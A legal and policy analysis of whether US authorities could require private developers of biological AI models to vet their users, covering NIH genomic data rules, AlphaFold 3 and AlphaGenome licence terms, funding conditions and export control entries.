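# Legal authority to require gated access to privately developed biological AI models

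## How genomic data are gated, and why the gate stops at private models

Biological AI models are trained mainly on biological data, such as DNA, RNA or protein sequences and structures, to predict or design them. Scientists use these models in drug development, agriculture and industrial biology, but some could also help a person who wants to do harm. For example, some tools guide vaccine developers by estimating how deadly a new virus is or how readily it spreads, and the same estimates could help someone design a more dangerous variant (Carter and Butchello, 2026). *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*, which Carter and Butchello wrote for the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a US non-profit that works on nuclear and biological security, recommends gated access to the riskier models. Gated access, which many specialists call managed access, means that only approved users may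 use or download a model or dataset, under stated conditions.

Human genome data have had such gates for years. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of biomedical research, decides who may see much of the genetic data that its grants pay for. Its power comes from agreements. Researchers accept its conditions in return for grants or data, and the people who give their DNA limit how it may be used. No such agreement binds a private developer, meaning a company or non-profit that trained its model without public funding and without data that came with access conditions. To make such a developer check its users, the government would need some other legal power. Congress wrote most of the candidate statutes, such as those on export control and dangerous pathogens, for other purposes.

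### Consent, certification and approval

NIH's current rules are in its Genomic Data Sharing Policy (NIH 2014), which has applied to grant applications since 25 January 2015. The policy covers research that generates large-scale genomic data and is wholly or partly funded by NIH. It generally excludes studies of fewer than 100 people. Compliance becomes a term of the grant or contract, so researchers must accept the rules to receive the money.

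The process starts with consent. NIH expects researchers to ask people who give their DNA to agree to future research and wide sharing, and to explain in the consent form whether their data will go to an open or a controlled repository. It expects this consent even for stored tissue and cell lines that no longer carry a name, because advances in genetics have made it easier to trace a genome back to a person. Participants may limit their consent, for example to research on one disease, and NIH can accept the data with that limit attached. They may also withdraw consent later, though NIH acknowledges that it cannot always retrieve data it has already shared.

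The university or hospital that ran the study then uses the consent forms to set conditions on the use of the data. Its ethics board (in US terms, an institutional review board) reads the forms, and an official with power to bind the institution signs a certification for NIH that lists any conditions. If the participants explicitly agreed to unrestricted access, anyone may download the data, as with the 1000 Genomes Project, a public catalogue of human genetic variation. Otherwise the data go into a controlled repository. The best known is NIH's database of Genotypes and Phenotypes (dbGaP).

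A scientist elsewhere who wants access to controlled data must submit a request and sign a data use agreement. NIH's current agreement, in force since 25 January 2025, is between the lead scientist, the scientist's institution and NIH. The lead scientist must hold a permanent post at about the level of a professor or senior scientist, so students and postdoctoral researchers cannot apply in their own names. The request describes the planned research in one or two paragraphs, and an official who can legally commit the institution must approve it. Collaborators at another university must submit their own request. NIH posts each successful applicant's name and project online.

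An NIH data access committee then bases its decision mainly on whether the planned research fits the limits in the certification. Under the 2025 agreement, NIH may also refuse or stop a project that could seriously harm participants, the groups they belong to or US national security, and it keeps the right to refuse for any other reason. This discretion has drawbacks. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that committees can take months, that scientists have complained of arbitrary or obscure decisions, and that unsuccessful applicants have little or no chance of appeal.

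Approval lasts one year, after which the scientist renews the project or closes it. The data may be used only for the approved project. Users may not try to identify participants, sell the data or share them with anyone outside the approved request, and they must report any breach within 24 hours. When the project closes, they destroy their copies and any data derived from them, except for an encrypted minimum they may keep to satisfy record-keeping rules and support published results.

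### What happens to a user who breaks the rules

NIH's main sanction is to revoke a user's access to controlled data, and it may do so for every dataset at once, including those unrelated to the breach. NIH's *Genomic Data User Code of Conduct* carries a similar warning. If the user also holds an NIH grant, the agency can withhold funding, because compliance is a term of the grant, but it cannot use this sanction against users without grants.

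Most users appear to comply with the data use agreement. NIH's *Categories, Statistics, and Summary Information on Policy Violations* classifies any failure to follow the agreement as a violation. NIH (2018) counted 38 violations from 2007 to July 2018, against 42,292 approved requests, or fewer than one per thousand approvals. In one case the agency had 49 users destroy their copies of a dataset. The true number of violations may be higher, because these figures cover only those NIH learned of, and the agreement relies heavily on users to report themselves. When NIH (2025) proposed a new policy for all its controlled-access data in December 2025, it cited a call from the Government Accountability Office, the audit arm of Congress, for proactive checks on compliance.

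None of these steps relies on a general power over genetic data. When NIH put a draft of the policy out for public comment in late 2013, some commenters complained that its consent rules went further than the federal regulations on human research, and others asked for the legal basis. NIH answered that it may set expectations beyond what the law requires when they advance its mission. A funder can set such conditions for its grantees, and the holder of a dataset can set similar ones for people who want a copy, as UK Biobank does with its health and genetic data on British volunteers. Neither can impose conditions on people who don't seek its money or data.

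One duty in the system does come from a statute, section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act. Under it, NIH issues certificates of confidentiality, which forbid researchers to disclose participants' identities, and NIH's data use agreement applies the duty to approved users "whether or not funded by the NIH". That phrase covers private companies, but only those that request the data and receive a copy. The duty protects names and other sensitive information about identifiable people, which a virus genome does not contain.

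### When a model counts as data

Researchers also train generative AI models on controlled genomic data. These models produce new text, images or sequences that resemble their training data. Training produces a set of weights, the learned numbers that anyone who also has the model's code can use to run the model. Because generative models sometimes memorise parts of their training data, a scientist who shares the weights may also share fragments of a participant's genome.

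NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (NOT-OD-25-081, 28 March 2025) brought generative models under the existing agreement. Users had already promised not to pass on "data derivatives", meaning data that they derive from a controlled dataset. NIH now counts a generative model, including its parameters (weights and similar learned values), as a derivative. Approved users may still train generative models if NIH has approved that use. They may share a model only with collaborators who are also approved users, and they may not keep it after the project closes, although they may ask to renew an expiring project to keep using the model. A user who pastes controlled data into a public AI tool also breaks the agreement.

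NIH could treat model weights as derivatives by issuing a notice, without a new statute, because the agreement defines a derivative to include any data that NIH explicitly designates as one. NIH may also end the agreement at any time and for any reason, so a developer would gain little in practice by objecting that weights are not data.

NIH later described the restriction as a temporary pause and asked the public how developers could protect the data when they build, keep and share models. It has since tightened related rules in the same way. Since 1 November 2025, NIH has applied standard terms of access and committee review across its controlled-access repositories. It has also barred access by "countries of concern", a US government label for states it regards as adversaries, according to a University of Pittsburgh bulletin to its researchers. NIH's April 2026 *Update to Standard Language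 for Developer Terms of Access* covers people who build tools on controlled data, and NIH added the new language to the terms and conditions of its awards.

For the models it covers, the 2025 notice is stricter than ordinary gated access, because an outsider who wants the weights must first become an approved user of the data and a collaborator on the project. Coverage depends on signing for controlled data, so the notice applies to a drug company that signs, even if it has never taken a federal grant, but not to a company that trains a far more capable model on other data. Because the notice aims only to protect the privacy of the people who gave their DNA, it does not require even a company that has signed to check whether users of its other models might misuse a pathogen sequence.

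### Sequences that nobody signs for

Under its 2014 policy, NIH expects grantees to make genomic data from microbes and other non-human organisms public, generally no later than the first publication. Grantees may use any widely used repository, such as GenBank, NIH's own public archive of genetic sequences. The consent and privacy concerns that justify controlling access to human data don't apply to microbes. The December 2025 proposal would limit the genomic policy to human data, according to CITI Program, a provider of training in research ethics and compliance. Public archives also hold most of the protein sequences and structures on which developers train protein models.

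Some pathogen databases check their users. GISAID, which collects genomes of influenza and other viruses, requires users to register with an institutional email address and agree to its terms, as Carter and Butchello note. Those terms bind only the people who accept them. A developer who does not want to accept them can use the open archives instead, but will lack any sequences held only by GISAID.

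Bloomfield and colleagues find the same boundary in older US rules on laboratory research. The NIH guidelines on recombinant and synthetic DNA, which they call the backbone of US biosafety policy, apply only to institutions that accept NIH grants. US policy on dual-use research, which could serve harmful as well as useful ends, has had the same limit. Much pathogen research and model development happens in organisations without government support, where voluntary commitments are often the only constraint. Bloomfield and colleagues propose graded tiers of control for newly created pathogen data, and they want any future rules to bind all scientists, whoever funds their work.

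Evo 2, for example, is a genome model trained on open data. The Arc Institute, a non-profit research organisation in California, built it with outside partners and released it in 2025. *Evaluating DNA function understanding in genomic language models using evolutionarily implausible sequences* (2025) reports that Evo 2 was trained on 8.8 trillion tokens from all domains of life, where a token is one letter of DNA. Its predecessor, Evo, was trained on about 300 billion tokens, all from prokaryotes, which are bacteria and similar single-celled organisms.

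The Arc team released Evo 2 with open weights, which anyone may download. It could have chosen hosted access, in which people use a model over the internet while the weights stay on the developer's computers. A host can register users, watch for unusual patterns of requests and refuse some requests. Carter and Butchello argue that hosting can also widen access, since many scientists lack the computers or skills to run a large model themselves. Open release has scientific value because other researchers can inspect the model, reproduce its results and build on it. But anyone with the weights and enough computing power can also remove safeguards, train the model further and pass it on, and the developer cannot recall it. NIH was able to have 49 people destroy a dataset because it knew who they were, whereas a developer who publishes weights has no list of who holds them.

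As a precaution, the Arc team left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals and plants, out of the training data. No grant terms or consent forms required this. Bloomfield and colleagues report that, as a result, Evo 2 did poorly on tests of fitness prediction for viruses that infect humans. They describe a similar loss in ESM3, a protein model from the company EvolutionaryScale, after its developers left out viral proteins. Some of these researchers later gave Evo 2 additional training on viruses that infect humans, which partly reversed the effect of the Arc team's exclusion.

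Open data also weaken any gate that covers only a model's weights. Carter and Butchello point out that anyone with a model's code and training data can train a model of equivalent performance if they have the skill and can afford the computing. For a large model, that cost may keep most people out, but it will not keep out a well-funded company, which may then decide for itself who gets access to the model it trains.

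### A hypothetical company and four questions

Suppose a US company with no federal money trains a genome model on this scale. It takes all its sequences from public archives that require no signature and, unlike the Arc team, keeps the viruses in, including those that infect people. Suppose also that the training run takes about 2 × 10^24 computing operations, which matters because some AI laws apply only above a stated amount of computing. That figure is realistic. By a common rule of thumb, a training run needs about six operations per parameter per token, so a model with 40 billion parameters and 8.8 trillion training tokens would need 6 × (4 × 10^10) × (8.8 × 10^12) operations, or about 2.1 × 10^24.

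The company may publish the weights, host the model for anyone to use, or vet each user. NIH cannot influence the choice, because the company has no NIH grant and has signed no agreement to use NIH data. Whether some other law, order or proposal could require the company to vet users depends on four questions.

1. Does the authority cover the model? Rules about pathogen samples or human genomes may not extend to a file of learned numbers, and rules about exported technology may exempt whatever a developer publishes.
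2. Does it bind a private developer? The NIH system fails here, because its conditions apply only to people who want NIH's money or data.
3. Can it require the vetting of all users? NIH screens every applicant for controlled data, American or foreign. A power that concerns only foreign recipients would leave an American at home free to use the model unchecked.
4. Does it carry a sanction that works abroad? The loss of NIH access hurts a foreign scientist who will need more data next year. It means nothing to someone overseas who already has a copy of the weights and wants nothing further from the developer.

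## Contract: the AlphaFold 3 weights

A private developer can gate its own model without special legal authority by requiring each user to accept a contract before receiving the weights. Google DeepMind, Google's AI lab, did this with AlphaFold 3. It built the model with Isomorphic Labs, a drug-design company also owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. AlphaFold 3 predicts the three-dimensional structures of proteins, DNA, RNA and smaller molecules, and how they bind to one another.

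Google did not release the weights when it announced the model in May 2024. Google's *AlphaFold 3 predicts the structure and interactions of all of life's molecules* introduced AlphaFold Server, a free website for running the model for non-commercial research. Google released the code and began giving out the weights on 11 November 2024, according to The Decoder's *Google DeepMind releases AlphaFold 3 for scientific use* (2024).

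### Who may have the weights, and on what terms

Google gates only the weights, which scientists must apply for. Anyone may download the code, which Google DeepMind's *AlphaFold 3* code page now offers under the Apache 2.0 licence, an open-source licence that allows commercial use.

Applicants first fill in Google DeepMind's AlphaFold 3 request form with their name, their country, an email address at their organisation, and a link to a public website that confirms the organisation exists. Google decides at its sole discretion and aims to reply within two or three business days, whereas an NIH committee can take months to decide on a request for genomic data.

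Only non-commercial organisations such as universities, non-profit institutes, government bodies and news organisations qualify for access to the weights. Their staff may not use the weights or the model's predictions for any commercial activity, including research on behalf of a company. They also may not use the predictions to train a similar structure-prediction model.

Users may share the weights inside their organisation, within the terms, but may not publish them or pass them to outsiders. Google considers a copy legitimate only if the user received it directly from Google, so a collaborator at another university must request the weights separately. Boston University, which offers AlphaFold 3 on its shared computing cluster, has each user obtain a personal copy. Users may publish, share and adapt the model's predictions if they flag any changes and tell recipients that Google's terms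 for outputs still apply.

Google puts a unique identifier in each weights file and links it to the request to help it trace leaks. It keeps the request and time-stamped download records for an extended period, even if the user deletes the Google account they used. If a copy appeared on a file-sharing site, Google could probably tell whose it was, unless someone had found and removed the identifier.

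Google designed this gate largely to protect a business. According to Understanding AI's *An unlikely ally for open-source protein-folding models*, Pushmeet Kohli, who leads DeepMind's science work, told *Nature* that the company had to balance access for scientists against Alphabet's plans for commercial drug discovery through Isomorphic Labs. The main restrictions that Google lists at the top of the form concern commerce and rival models, and none mentions pathogens. Google has since opened a paid route. According to Google Cloud's *AlphaFold 3* documentation, customers can request access to the model for commercial use.

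A developer could use the same contractual tools for biosecurity instead, by asking applicants which organisms they study, checking their laboratory's safety record, or refusing anyone whose institution would not vouch for them. Contract law would allow these checks but not require them.

### What the owner can do about a breach

The contract for AlphaGenome, Google DeepMind's DNA model, shows more fully what remedies a developer can give itself. The *AlphaGenome Model Parameters Terms of Use* (2025) let Google end a user's rights at any time, after which the user must delete every copy. Google may also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop, without first proving that the breach cost it money. If a government authority or anyone else takes Google to court over a user's unlawful conduct, the user must cover the resulting costs and fines, to the extent the law allows.

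The terms also prohibit dangerous, illegal or malicious uses, and users must confirm that they do not live in a country under US embargo. Disputes go to the courts of Santa Clara County, California, unless the user's local law prevents it. Google leaves the choice of court and governing law open for users acting for a government other than the US federal government, so the parties to a dispute with a foreign state laboratory would first have to settle which court should hear it.

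Google's terms do not give it a right to inspect users' computers, and they do not require the yearly renewal that NIH demands. A stricter developer could add both but would still struggle to detect misuse on someone else's machine. Google reserves the right to restrict a violator's use, but only "to the extent feasible".

A private contract also leaves enforcement to the company. A government that is not a party generally cannot sue under it, and ordinary damages compensate the company only for its own loss, not for the danger to the public. If a university researcher gave gated weights to a friend who wanted to make a virus more transmissible, the developer might have no measurable financial loss and might prefer to avoid the publicity of a lawsuit.

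The company can also remove the gate. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind open-sources AlphaGenome medical research model* (2026), Google first offered AlphaGenome in June 2025 only as a hosted service for non-commercial research, then released the weights in January 2026. The AlphaGenome terms let non-commercial users pass the weights on to other non-commercial organisations, which the AlphaFold 3 terms forbid. On 17 November 2026, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) announced that any Google Cloud project could deploy AlphaGenome without an access request. Google may have had good scientific reasons for each step, but it didn't need permission because no law required the gate.

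### Strangers who obtain leaked weights

If an approved user posts the AlphaFold 3 weights online and a stranger downloads them, Google can sue the approved user for breach of contract, but the stranger has not signed any agreement with Google.

One response is to write terms meant to bind anyone who uses the file. Under Google DeepMind's terms for AlphaGenome, using the weights counts as accepting the terms, and anyone who passes the weights on must include a copy of them. This may work as long as scientists follow that rule. But US courts generally enforce such terms only against people who had reasonable notice of them, and a stranger who finds the file without the terms on a file-sharing site may have had none.

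Copyright would be a stronger tool than contract, since an owner can enforce it against people who never agreed to a licence, but it is unsettled whether copyright protects weights. US copyright covers only works with a human author, and a training algorithm, rather than a person, sets the individual weights. A developer can argue that its engineers shaped the result by choosing the data, the model's design and the training settings. If courts reject that argument, a licence that forbids copying will still bind the people who accept it, but the developer will have no copyright claim to use against people who haven't.

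A trade secret claim looks more promising, at least at first. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects information that has economic value because others do not know it, if the owner takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. Google could cite its request form, its ban on sharing and its file identifiers as reasonable steps. It could then sue a stranger who acquired or used the weights while knowing, or having reason to know, that someone had leaked them in breach of a duty. A court could order the stranger to stop and award damages.

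A trade secret claim weakens as leaked weights spread. Once the weights are generally available they are no longer secret, and people who download them later face little legal risk, although the original leaker remains liable. A developer that publishes its own weights gives up the claim. Trade secrecy therefore works best against an identifiable rival that builds a product on stolen weights, and much less well against an anonymous person with a copy and no assets worth suing for, who may be the greater biosecurity concern.

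### Other models with similar abilities

People can get a model comparable to AlphaFold 3 without stealing its weights. Buntz (2026) reports in *Alphabet-spinoff Isomorphic Labs raises $2.1 billion in quest to ‘solve all disease’* that by May 2026 at least four alternatives (Boltz-2, Chai-1, OpenFold3 and RoseTTAFold All-Atom) roughly matched it on standard tests of how proteins bind small molecules.

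RoseTTAFold All-Atom came out in March 2024, shortly before AlphaFold 3. Chai-1 followed in September 2024, two months before Google began to share the AlphaFold 3 weights. Developers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the drug company Recursion released Boltz-2 in June 2025 under a licence that allows anyone to use, modify and redistribute it, including for profit. A preview of OpenFold3 came out in October 2025 on similarly permissive terms.

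Google's contract could do little to prevent this. It forbids users to train a competing model on AlphaFold 3's predictions, but rivals could work from the published paper and public data. The Protein Data Bank, the main public archive of measured protein structures, carries no copyright restrictions, as Google DeepMind notes in the list of databases it used.

The gate also gave other companies a reason to pay for an open alternative. OpenFold began in 2021 as an academic effort to reproduce AlphaFold 2, the previous version, and to publish the training code and data that DeepMind had not released. Drug companies fund it because they do not want to depend on Google, according to Understanding AI. In return they get a say in its research priorities and early access to its models, which OpenFold later releases to everyone.

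A company can keep its lead longer by disclosing less. Isomorphic Labs has kept its newer drug-design system, IsoDDE, entirely proprietary. In an early 2026 technical report, it claimed more than double AlphaFold 3's accuracy on the hardest cases in one test of unfamiliar proteins and molecules. Buntz describes academic developers as unsure how to replicate the results. A delay of a year or two can be useful for biosecurity because it gives governments and vaccine developers time to prepare, but it depends on what the leading company chooses to publish and how fast its competitors catch up.

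### Gating as a condition of public support

A government can make gating less dependent on the company's goodwill by paying for it. A developer that promises to vet its users in return for public support owes that duty to the state, which can stop the support or sue if the developer stops vetting them. NIH's data use agreements work on this principle, and a government could extend it to models.

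Grants are the simplest way to require gated access by contract. A funder that pays for a biological AI model can require the grantee to register users, keep the weights private or screen requests for hazardous sequences. A provider of computing time can set the same conditions, since training a large model takes more chips than most university groups own. A state that holds unpublished measurements, for example on how mutations change a virus, can share them only with developers who agree to gate access to any model they train on the data. A health ministry or defence laboratory that buys access to a model can require the seller, as a term of the purchase, to vet all its other customers.

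Carter and Butchello suggest that funders could offer hosting as another incentive for developers to gate their models. Running a reliable online service costs money and takes engineers, while uploading a weights file to a public site is nearly free. Academic developers may publish their weights simply because it is the cheapest way to let colleagues use the model. If a funder pays for the servers and user checks, these developers can afford to gate their models.

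The UK's AI Biosecurity Lab, which the government announced in October 2026, is an example of such a partnership. According to the launch text, carried by the St Kitts Nevis Observer, the government will put £100 million into the lab, an independent non-profit that will first work on detecting biological threats early and speeding up vaccines and treatments. OpenAI has pledged £100 million in computing and model credits, along with "trusted access" to its most capable relevant models. Anthropic has pledged up to £100 million in credits, access and technical support. Basecamp Research, a British company that builds AI models of biology, will also give the lab access to its models.

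In this arrangement, most of the support goes from the companies to a public project. The lab gains access to models it might not otherwise be able to use, but the government announced no requirement that the companies vet their other users. The government could seek one later, perhaps in return for the lab's data or as a term of a future contract. Its leverage would depend on how much the companies valued the partnership, and they could leave if they found the requirement too burdensome.

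Public computing time would be worth little to the hypothetical company whose training run takes about 2 × 10^24 operations. Suppose it rents chips that each sustain 3.5 × 10^14 operations per second, about a third of the rated peak of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip. The run needs (2 × 10^24) ÷ (3.5 × 10^14) ≈ 5.7 × 10^9 chip-seconds, or roughly 1.6 million chip-hours. At an assumed $2.50 an hour, the final run costs about $4 million. Staff and failed experiments would add to this, but a start-up with private investors could plausibly afford it.

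Richer developers have still less reason to accept conditions. Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced on 17 November that it had raised $5 billion in a round that attracted more money than it sought. The investors included the UK Sovereign AI Fund, so the British state has a stake in the company. An investor can ask for commitments on access before it invests, but a company with more offers than it needs can take someone else's money instead.

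Conditions on support can also drive away the developers for whom they are most needed. A team that already wants to vet its users will readily accept a grant that requires it, but a team committed to open release can look for a donor with no such rule or do without. The conditions are still useful because many biological models come from universities that rely on public money. They give the government no leverage over a company that has private capital, public sequences and rented chips and wants to publish its weights.

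## Export control lists: from gene-synthesis software to model weights

Export control may give a government power over developers it cannot influence through funding. US law requires companies to get a licence before they send certain goods, software and technology abroad, whether or not they have taken public money. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR) set the rules for civilian items that also have military uses. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces them under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 (ECRA).

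An export licence works much like gated access. The exporter tells BIS who will receive the item and what they will do with it, and BIS can refuse or set conditions, such as a ban on passing the item on. But exporters mostly need licences for items on BIS's control list, and the list has no entry for biological AI models.

### How a list entry leads to a licence

The Commerce Control List describes items in technical terms and gives each entry an Export Control Classification Number (ECCN), such as 2D352. The first digit shows the broad category, here materials processing, and the letter shows the type of item. D means software, and E means technology, which in the EAR is information needed to develop, produce or use a product.

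Each entry also gives a reason for control and points to a column in a country chart. An X in that column, in the row for the destination, means the export needs a licence unless the EAR provide an exception. Items that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons ("CB" items) have several columns. CB Column 1, which covers dangerous pathogens, has an X for every country, including Canada. CB Column 2, which covers much of the related equipment and software, generally has no X for members of the Australia Group.

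The Australia Group is an informal body of 42 countries and the EU that coordinates export controls on chemicals, biological agents and related equipment. It first met in 1985, after Iraq used chemical weapons in its war with Iran. Its members, which do not include China, agree on common lists and then write them into their own laws.

When an exporter applies for a licence for a CB item, BIS and other departments ask whether the export would make a material contribution to a chemical or biological weapon. A 1995 executive order gives them 90 days to settle an application or refer it to the President.

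Most commercial products match no specific entry. BIS classifies these products as EAR99, and companies can send them to most countries without a licence. But an exporter needs a licence for any item, listed or not, if it knows that the recipient will use the item for a biological weapon. It also needs one to export to organisations on BIS's Entity List, which names foreign bodies that BIS considers a security risk. In December 2021 BIS added China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and eleven of its institutes. BIS can also send a company an is-informed letter, which requires a licence for an export that is otherwise unrestricted.

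### Software for DNA synthesisers

ECCN 2D352 is the list entry closest in subject to a genome model. It concerns the software that runs DNA synthesisers, machines that build DNA from a sequence on a computer. BIS already controlled synthesisers that can make strands longer than 1,500 bases with an error rate below 5% in a single run. In October 2021 it added software that is designed for these machines and is "capable of designing and building functional genetic elements from digital sequence data". A functional genetic element is a piece of DNA, such as a gene, that works inside a cell.

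BIS explained in the Federal Register (2021) that a person with this software and a synthesiser could make a pathogen or toxin without first obtaining a sample or any genetic material already on the control list. BIS had proposed the entry in November 2020 under a section of ECRA on emerging technologies, which also directs the government to propose such controls to international groups. The Australia Group discussed the idea at a meeting in May 2021 and adopted it under a procedure in which a measure passes unless a member objects by a set date. Most of the programme's earlier controls had also come through international groups. According to a 2021 BIS press release, its earlier rules had covered 37 technologies, and the controls on all but one had come this way.

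The entry uses CB Column 2, so whether an export needs a licence depends largely on its destination. Duffy, Ostrau and Chalat, in *New Controls on Biotech Software May Restrict Exports, Trigger CFIUS Filings*, list China, Singapore and Israel among the destinations that require one. Exports to EU states, most NATO members, Japan, India and South Korea do not need a licence. BIS therefore expected only about 15 licence applications.

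One commenter on the proposal objected to the words "capable of", arguing that an exporter might not know its product could do something it was never meant to do. BIS replied that an entry limited to software designed for making pathogens would be far too narrow. The objection would carry more weight for biological AI models, because developers often learn what a model can do only by testing it after training, and some abilities appear only when someone else trains it further.

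The hypothetical company's genome model would probably still fall outside 2D352, because the company designed it to analyse and propose sequences, not to run a synthesiser, and it cannot build anything. If the company sold a synthesiser program containing the model, the entry could apply to the whole product. BIS also controls technology for developing 2D352 software, which could include proprietary algorithms or design specifications, according to Mondaq's *Department of Commerce Expands Export Controls Related to Certain Life Sciences Software*. The company might therefore need a licence to supply the weights to a foreign synthesiser maker for use in such a program, even if it did not need one to send the same weights to a university.

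### Instruments that produce data for AI

In January 2025 BIS added export controls on some instruments that produce biological data, which can be used to train AI models. The new entry, ECCN 3A069, covers advanced flow cytometers and cell sorters, which measure many features of individual cells at high speed, and certain mass spectrometers specially designed to study large numbers of proteins.

In its *Commerce Implements New Controls to Address National Security Risks Related to Biotechnology* (2025), BIS described the instruments as well suited to generating large, detailed datasets, which scientists can analyse to learn how molecules, cells and organisms work. It said biotechnology could strengthen the armed forces of hostile states, particularly when combined with AI and biological design tools, and that some countries were already seeking a military advantage in this way.

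The licence rules are stricter than those for synthesiser software. *BIS Increases Export Controls on Key Biotech Equipment* (WilmerHale, 2025) reports that exporters need a licence for every destination outside a group of close allies, and that BIS presumes it will refuse applications for several groups of countries, including those under a US arms embargo. It adds that a companion entry, 3E069, covers the technology for developing or producing the instruments.

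Neither entry covers the data the instruments produce or models trained on those data. A US company could measure a million cells on a controlled cytometer and send the results abroad without needing a licence under 3A069. The controls may slow a foreign laboratory building its own protein or cell datasets, but they make little difference to a developer that trains on DNA sequences from public archives, as the hypothetical company does.

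### The entry for model weights

BIS has listed model weights only once. In the last week of the Biden administration, it published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which mainly set worldwide licence requirements for advanced AI chips. The rule also created ECCN 4E091 for the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with 10^26 or more operations. BIS left out open weights and any closed model less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign user could download the open model instead.

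BIS classified model weights as technology (the E in 4E091) rather than software. It also gave the entry a foreign direct product rule, which extends US export controls to certain items made abroad with US technology. The entry could therefore cover weights that a foreign developer trained on US chips in a foreign data centre.

The rule also had some effect inside the United States. According to Faegre Drinker's *US Department of Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule*, BIS published a warning sign for US cloud companies that train an advanced model for the American subsidiary of a foreign company and then hand over the weights. The cloud company would have had to consider whether its customer might send the weights abroad. BIS was concerned about the customer's foreign ownership and did not ask for similar care with American-owned customers.

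No company ever had to obtain a licence under the entry. Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, but that month BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and its head told enforcement officials not to apply it, as Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* reports. The formal repeal, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), took effect on 19 November 2026 and confirms that BIS never enforced the earlier rule. It removed both 4E091 and the entry's foreign direct product rule, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026).

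Even if 4E091 were in force, it would not cover the hypothetical company's model. The training run used 2 × 10^24 operations, one-fiftieth of the threshold, which BIS chose with large general-purpose models in mind.

The November rule regulates access to chips instead. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if they know the centre will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or other arms-embargoed countries. An Nvidia H100 counts for about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 of these chips. The hypothetical company's training run takes about 1.6 million chip-hours, so 760 chips would finish it in about 2,100 hours, or three months. A Chinese company could therefore train a similar genome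 model in a foreign data centre without passing the threshold, if the centre had no other customers headquartered in these countries.

### Are weights "required" to make a listed pathogen?

BIS might not need a new entry if an existing one already covered the weights. ECCN 1C351 lists dangerous human and animal pathogens and toxins, such as Ebola virus and ricin. ECCN 1C353 covers related genetic material, including DNA that codes for genes specific to a listed virus. ECCN 1E001 covers technology for developing or producing these items. Because technology for listed pathogens comes under CB Column 1, a developer whose weights met the description in 1E001 would need a licence to send them to any foreign country.

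The EAR limit this control to technology that is "required" for a listed item, meaning only the portion "peculiarly responsible" for the features that put the item on the list. In the definition's example, BIS controls a product if it runs at 400 megahertz or more. A factory using technologies A, B and C can make versions that run at no more than 399 megahertz, but adding D and E lets it reach 400. Only D and E are "required", although the factory needs all five to make the controlled product.

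Weights probably count as technology, because the EAR's definition includes information in electronic form and BIS classified weights that way in 4E091. They could also be used to develop a listed item, because "development" in the EAR includes design. It is harder to establish that they are "peculiarly responsible" for that development. The hypothetical model was trained on DNA from all kinds of organisms, and nobody can identify which of its 40 billion parameters hold information about Ebola virus. The company could compare its weights to technologies A, B and C, which have many uses and do not themselves bring a product over the control threshold. It could add that nobody needs its model to obtain the genes of a listed virus, because anyone can copy them from a public archive.

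BIS could point out that the definition allows "required" technology to be shared by different products, so a model's many harmless uses do not by themselves exclude it. A model might also propose a working variant of a listed virus that no public archive contains, in which case a published sequence would not be a substitute.

A general genome model probably falls outside 1E001. BIS would have a stronger case for controlling a model with extra training on a listed pathogen, similar to the training on human viruses that researchers later gave Evo 2. The change in the weights from such training resembles technologies D and E, because it supplies an ability that the original model lacked. A developer that trained a model only to design variants of Ebola virus would be unwise to send it abroad without asking BIS, which offers formal classifications to exporters who are unsure.

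The list also identifies pathogens and toxins by name. A model might help someone design a harmful protein that resembles no listed toxin, or a virus that contains no gene specific to a listed virus. Technology for making either would not be technology for a listed item, however dangerous the result.

### The exclusion for published material

A listed item can fall outside the EAR entirely if its owner publishes it. Section 734.7 (eCFR, *Published*, text as of August 2026) excludes unclassified technology or software that is available to the public "without restrictions upon its further dissemination". Posting it on a public website counts as publishing. So does submitting a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to a journal or to researchers doing fundamental research, if the author intends it to become public once accepted.

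Publishing does not require an export licence under the EAR. *Supplement No. 1 to Part 734*, in an older edition of the regulations, includes an official question about a scientist who wants to send a paper on a controlled subject to a foreign journal. The answer is that no licence is needed, because the EAR do not cover technology that the transaction itself makes public. *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023) also excludes from the EAR research results that the researchers intend to publish.

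Microsoft told the Commerce Department in 2024 that a model counts as published only if it is freely and publicly available with no limit on distribution, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Commerce Hears Arguments Favoring and Against Export Controls on AI Models*. On this reading, Boltz-2's weights are outside the EAR because its licence lets anyone pass the model on, while the AlphaFold 3 weights remain subject to the EAR because Google forbids users to pass them on. However, no entry on the control list appears to require an export licence for the AlphaFold 3 weights.

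The exclusion therefore gives developers an incentive to publish their weights. A company that vets its users and stops them from sharing the weights remains subject to export control, with its paperwork and penalties, but would have no further duty under the EAR if it posted the same weights for anyone. If BIS listed biological models without changing section 734.7, the new burden would fall only on developers who already restrict access.

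Published software is generally not subject to the EAR, but BIS has made exceptions for some encryption software and for files ready for use in a machine that makes guns. The gun exception resulted from a long dispute over free speech. BIS could add an exception for biological model weights by amending the regulation, but it has not done so.

### Germany, China and the open internet

Suppose the hypothetical company first emails its weights to a university laboratory in Germany. If the weights match no entry on the control list, as seems likely, the company needs no licence. It should check that the laboratory is not on the Entity List, but does not have to ask which organisms the laboratory studies or who else there will use the model. If BIS instead decided that the weights were technology for a listed pathogen, the company would need a licence even for Germany.

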